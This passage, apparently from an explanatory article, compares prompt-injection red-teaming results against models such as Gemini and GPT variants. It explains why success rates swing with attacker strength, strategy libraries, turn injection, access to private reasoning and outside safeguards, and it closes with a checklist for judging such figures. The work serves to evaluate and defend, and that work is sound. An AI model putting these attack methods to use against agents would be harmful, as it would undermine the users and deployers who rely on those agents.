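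The retests differed from the original tests in more than the number of attempts, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results came from extra attempts. Kurakin and colleagues kept the target (Gemini 3.8 Flash), the scenarios and the number of attempts constant, and varied the model that wrote the attacks and its library of attack strategies.

| Attacking model | Strategy library | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts |
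|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Empty | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Prepared in advance | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Empty at first, then updated after each success | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Empty | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Prepared in advance | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Empty at first, then updated after each success | 5% |

A tester could have reported that this model resisted 91% of scenarios or 5%, and either figure would have been correct for 150 attempts. The number of attempts doesn't account for what the attacker with the growing library had already learned, which by the last scenario included lessons from the other 99.

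Testing with weak attackers can produce a perfect score. When three Gemini Flash models wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. When a copy of itself wrote them, it resisted 87% of the scenarios, and only 66% after 320 attempts. A developer testing its strongest model with older, cheaper attackers would have seen none of these failures.

### A narrower search that found more

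Even with a strong attacker, a general search can miss failures that a more focused one would find. Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance was 60% against a general attacker and 36% against turn injection alone, a technique that fakes part of the conversation's structure, with 150 attempts in each case. Damianakis and Psounis take these figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model of that name.

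Since the general attacker could also use turn injection, a perfect general search would have broken at least the 64% of scenarios that the narrower search broke. The actual general search broke 40%, so it missed successful attacks in at least 24% of scenarios, probably because it spread its attempts over less productive ideas.

This doesn't mean that narrow searches are better in general, since an attacker restricted to a poor technique would find less. Choosing the technique may also take queries. If testers try ten techniques for 150 attempts each and report the most successful, they have used 1,500 attempts per scenario. A fair comparison would give the general attacker the same total.

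The 60% figure also depends on the setup. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the same model resisted between 5% and 91% of scenarios with the same number of attempts, so neither 60% nor 36% is meaningful as a measure of the model's robustness without a description of the attacker.

### Under 4% or over 90%

Wallace and colleagues report a success rate below 4% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. This seems to conflict with the much higher rates that Yin and colleagues later found on Luna and Terra.

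| | Wallace and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.6, with no variant given for this result | Luna, Terra and Sol |
| Reasoning effort | Roughly high | Medium |
| Scenarios | Replica of a late-2025 contest | 560 AgentDyn cases |
| Attacker | GPT-Red, trained on models up to GPT-5.5 | 4-billion-parameter model, trained on Luna and Terra |
| Feedback during the attack | Can test and revise drafts | None |
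| Measure | Average success rate across attempts | ASR@1 and ASR@10 |
| Safeguards outside the model | None | Those, if any, in the public API |
| Result | Below 4% | Luna 69.6% and 93.8%, Terra 18.3% and 45.0%, Sol 2.9% and 7.3% |

Part of the gap comes from using different measures. An average across attempts is closer to ASR@1 than to ASR@10, so it is fairer to compare OpenAI's figure of below 4% with the ASR@1 of 69.6% for Luna or 18.3% for Terra. Even this comparison is rough, because GPT-Red may test many drafts before it submits an attack.

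Reasoning effort explains very little, since Terra's ASR@1 was still 17.6% at high effort. The variant may matter far more. Yin and colleagues ran the same attacker on the same cases against all three variants, and its ASR@1 was 24 times as high on Luna as on Sol, partly because the attacker had trained on Luna and Terra but not on Sol. If OpenAI tested Sol, the two results would be similar in size, although the scenarios were different.

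The order of training also favoured OpenAI's defender, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks but GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. Yin and colleagues' attacker was much smaller, but it had trained directly against two of the targets after their release.

The results therefore don't contradict each other. OpenAI's figure shows that GPT-5.6 had become much harder for an existing attacker to break, and Yin and colleagues' figures show that two of its variants were still vulnerable to a new one. A company that deploys Luna should not rely on the lower number. Testing all three variants against GPT-Red on AgentDyn, or against the Terra attacker on the contest scenarios, would show how much of the gap comes from the attacker and how much from the scenarios.

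### What developers report

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Damianakis and Psounis cite this card and Google's Gemini 4 report as good examples of stating how many attempts each number is based on. In its adaptive tests of coding and computer use, Anthropic also gives the attacker more knowledge and more tries than most real attackers would have.

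Google rewards its automated red-teamer for finding new techniques rather than new wordings. But Damianakis and Psounis note that Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor how many succeeded. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether a better score reflects a stronger model or a search that left out the model's weakest area.

Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's attacker in more detail, including its starting model and what it can see. For buyers, the main weakness of their account is that they don't specify which variant the figure of below 4% applies to.

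Yin and colleagues' tests support Meta's claim that Muse Spark 1.3 resists injection better than version 1.2. The Terra attacker's ASR@1 fell from 14.2% on version 1.2 to 6.7% on version 1.3, and the ASR@1 of the attacker trained on version 1.2 fell from 61.9% to 45.4%. A model can therefore be more resistant than its predecessor and still fail in nearly half of one attacker's attempts.

Cards would be easier to compare if they also stated how capable the attacker was. Kurakin and colleagues suggest a possible indicator, the attacker's score on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Of the five attacking models they ran, those with higher scores generally broke more scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench and Gemini 3.8 Flash 22.3%. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but with the score a reader could at least recognize a test that used a weak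 attacker.

Developers also differ in which protections they leave on when testing. Products usually surround the model with classifiers, policy checks and requests for the user's confirmation. Tests of the model alone leave these out, which can make a large difference. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them once with each of three add-on defences. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked, which is a lower limit because the attacker had no chance to adapt.

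### A checklist for reading a success rate

1. How many times did the target run? The count should include drafts and any attempts on other scenarios from which the attacker learned. A curve showing success against attempts is more useful than a single number.

2. What could the attacker see? When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read Gemini 3.8 Flash's private reasoning, the share of scenarios it resisted fell from 73% to 61%. A test with hidden reasoning may understate the risk from an insider, or for an openly released model.

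3. Did the attacker train on this target, and did the target train on this attacker's output? A low success rate means most when the attacker was the last to train and did not face a cold start.

4. How often is the judge wrong? More attempts give a lenient judge more chances to record a false success, while strict judges err the other way. Kurakin and colleagues' scoring counts an agent as having resisted if it makes the attacker's tool call but gets a number in it wrong.

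5. Which techniques did the attacker try, and which ones worked? Of the 132 sub-techniques in AutoPI's list, 54 appear in none of the full sweep's successful injections, but some of them may simply have come too late in the sweep to be tried.

6. Did the agent remain useful? GPT-5.6-Sol finished 75.0% of its users' tasks while under attack, a figure that needs a comparison with its performance when nobody is attacking. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* lowered the share of tasks finished without an attack from 97.9% to 91.2%. The three add-on defences that Damianakis and Psounis tested lowered it by 18 to 32 points.

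7. Does the test favour the attacker or the defender? Knowing the user's exact task, retrying without being caught and facing no outside safeguards all help the attacker. Fixed injections, an outdated attacker and a small budget help the defender. A low success rate is reassuring if the conditions favoured the attacker, and a high one is alarming if they favoured the defender. A high rate under conditions that favour the attacker shows that a weakness exists, but gives little idea of how often anyone will exploit it.
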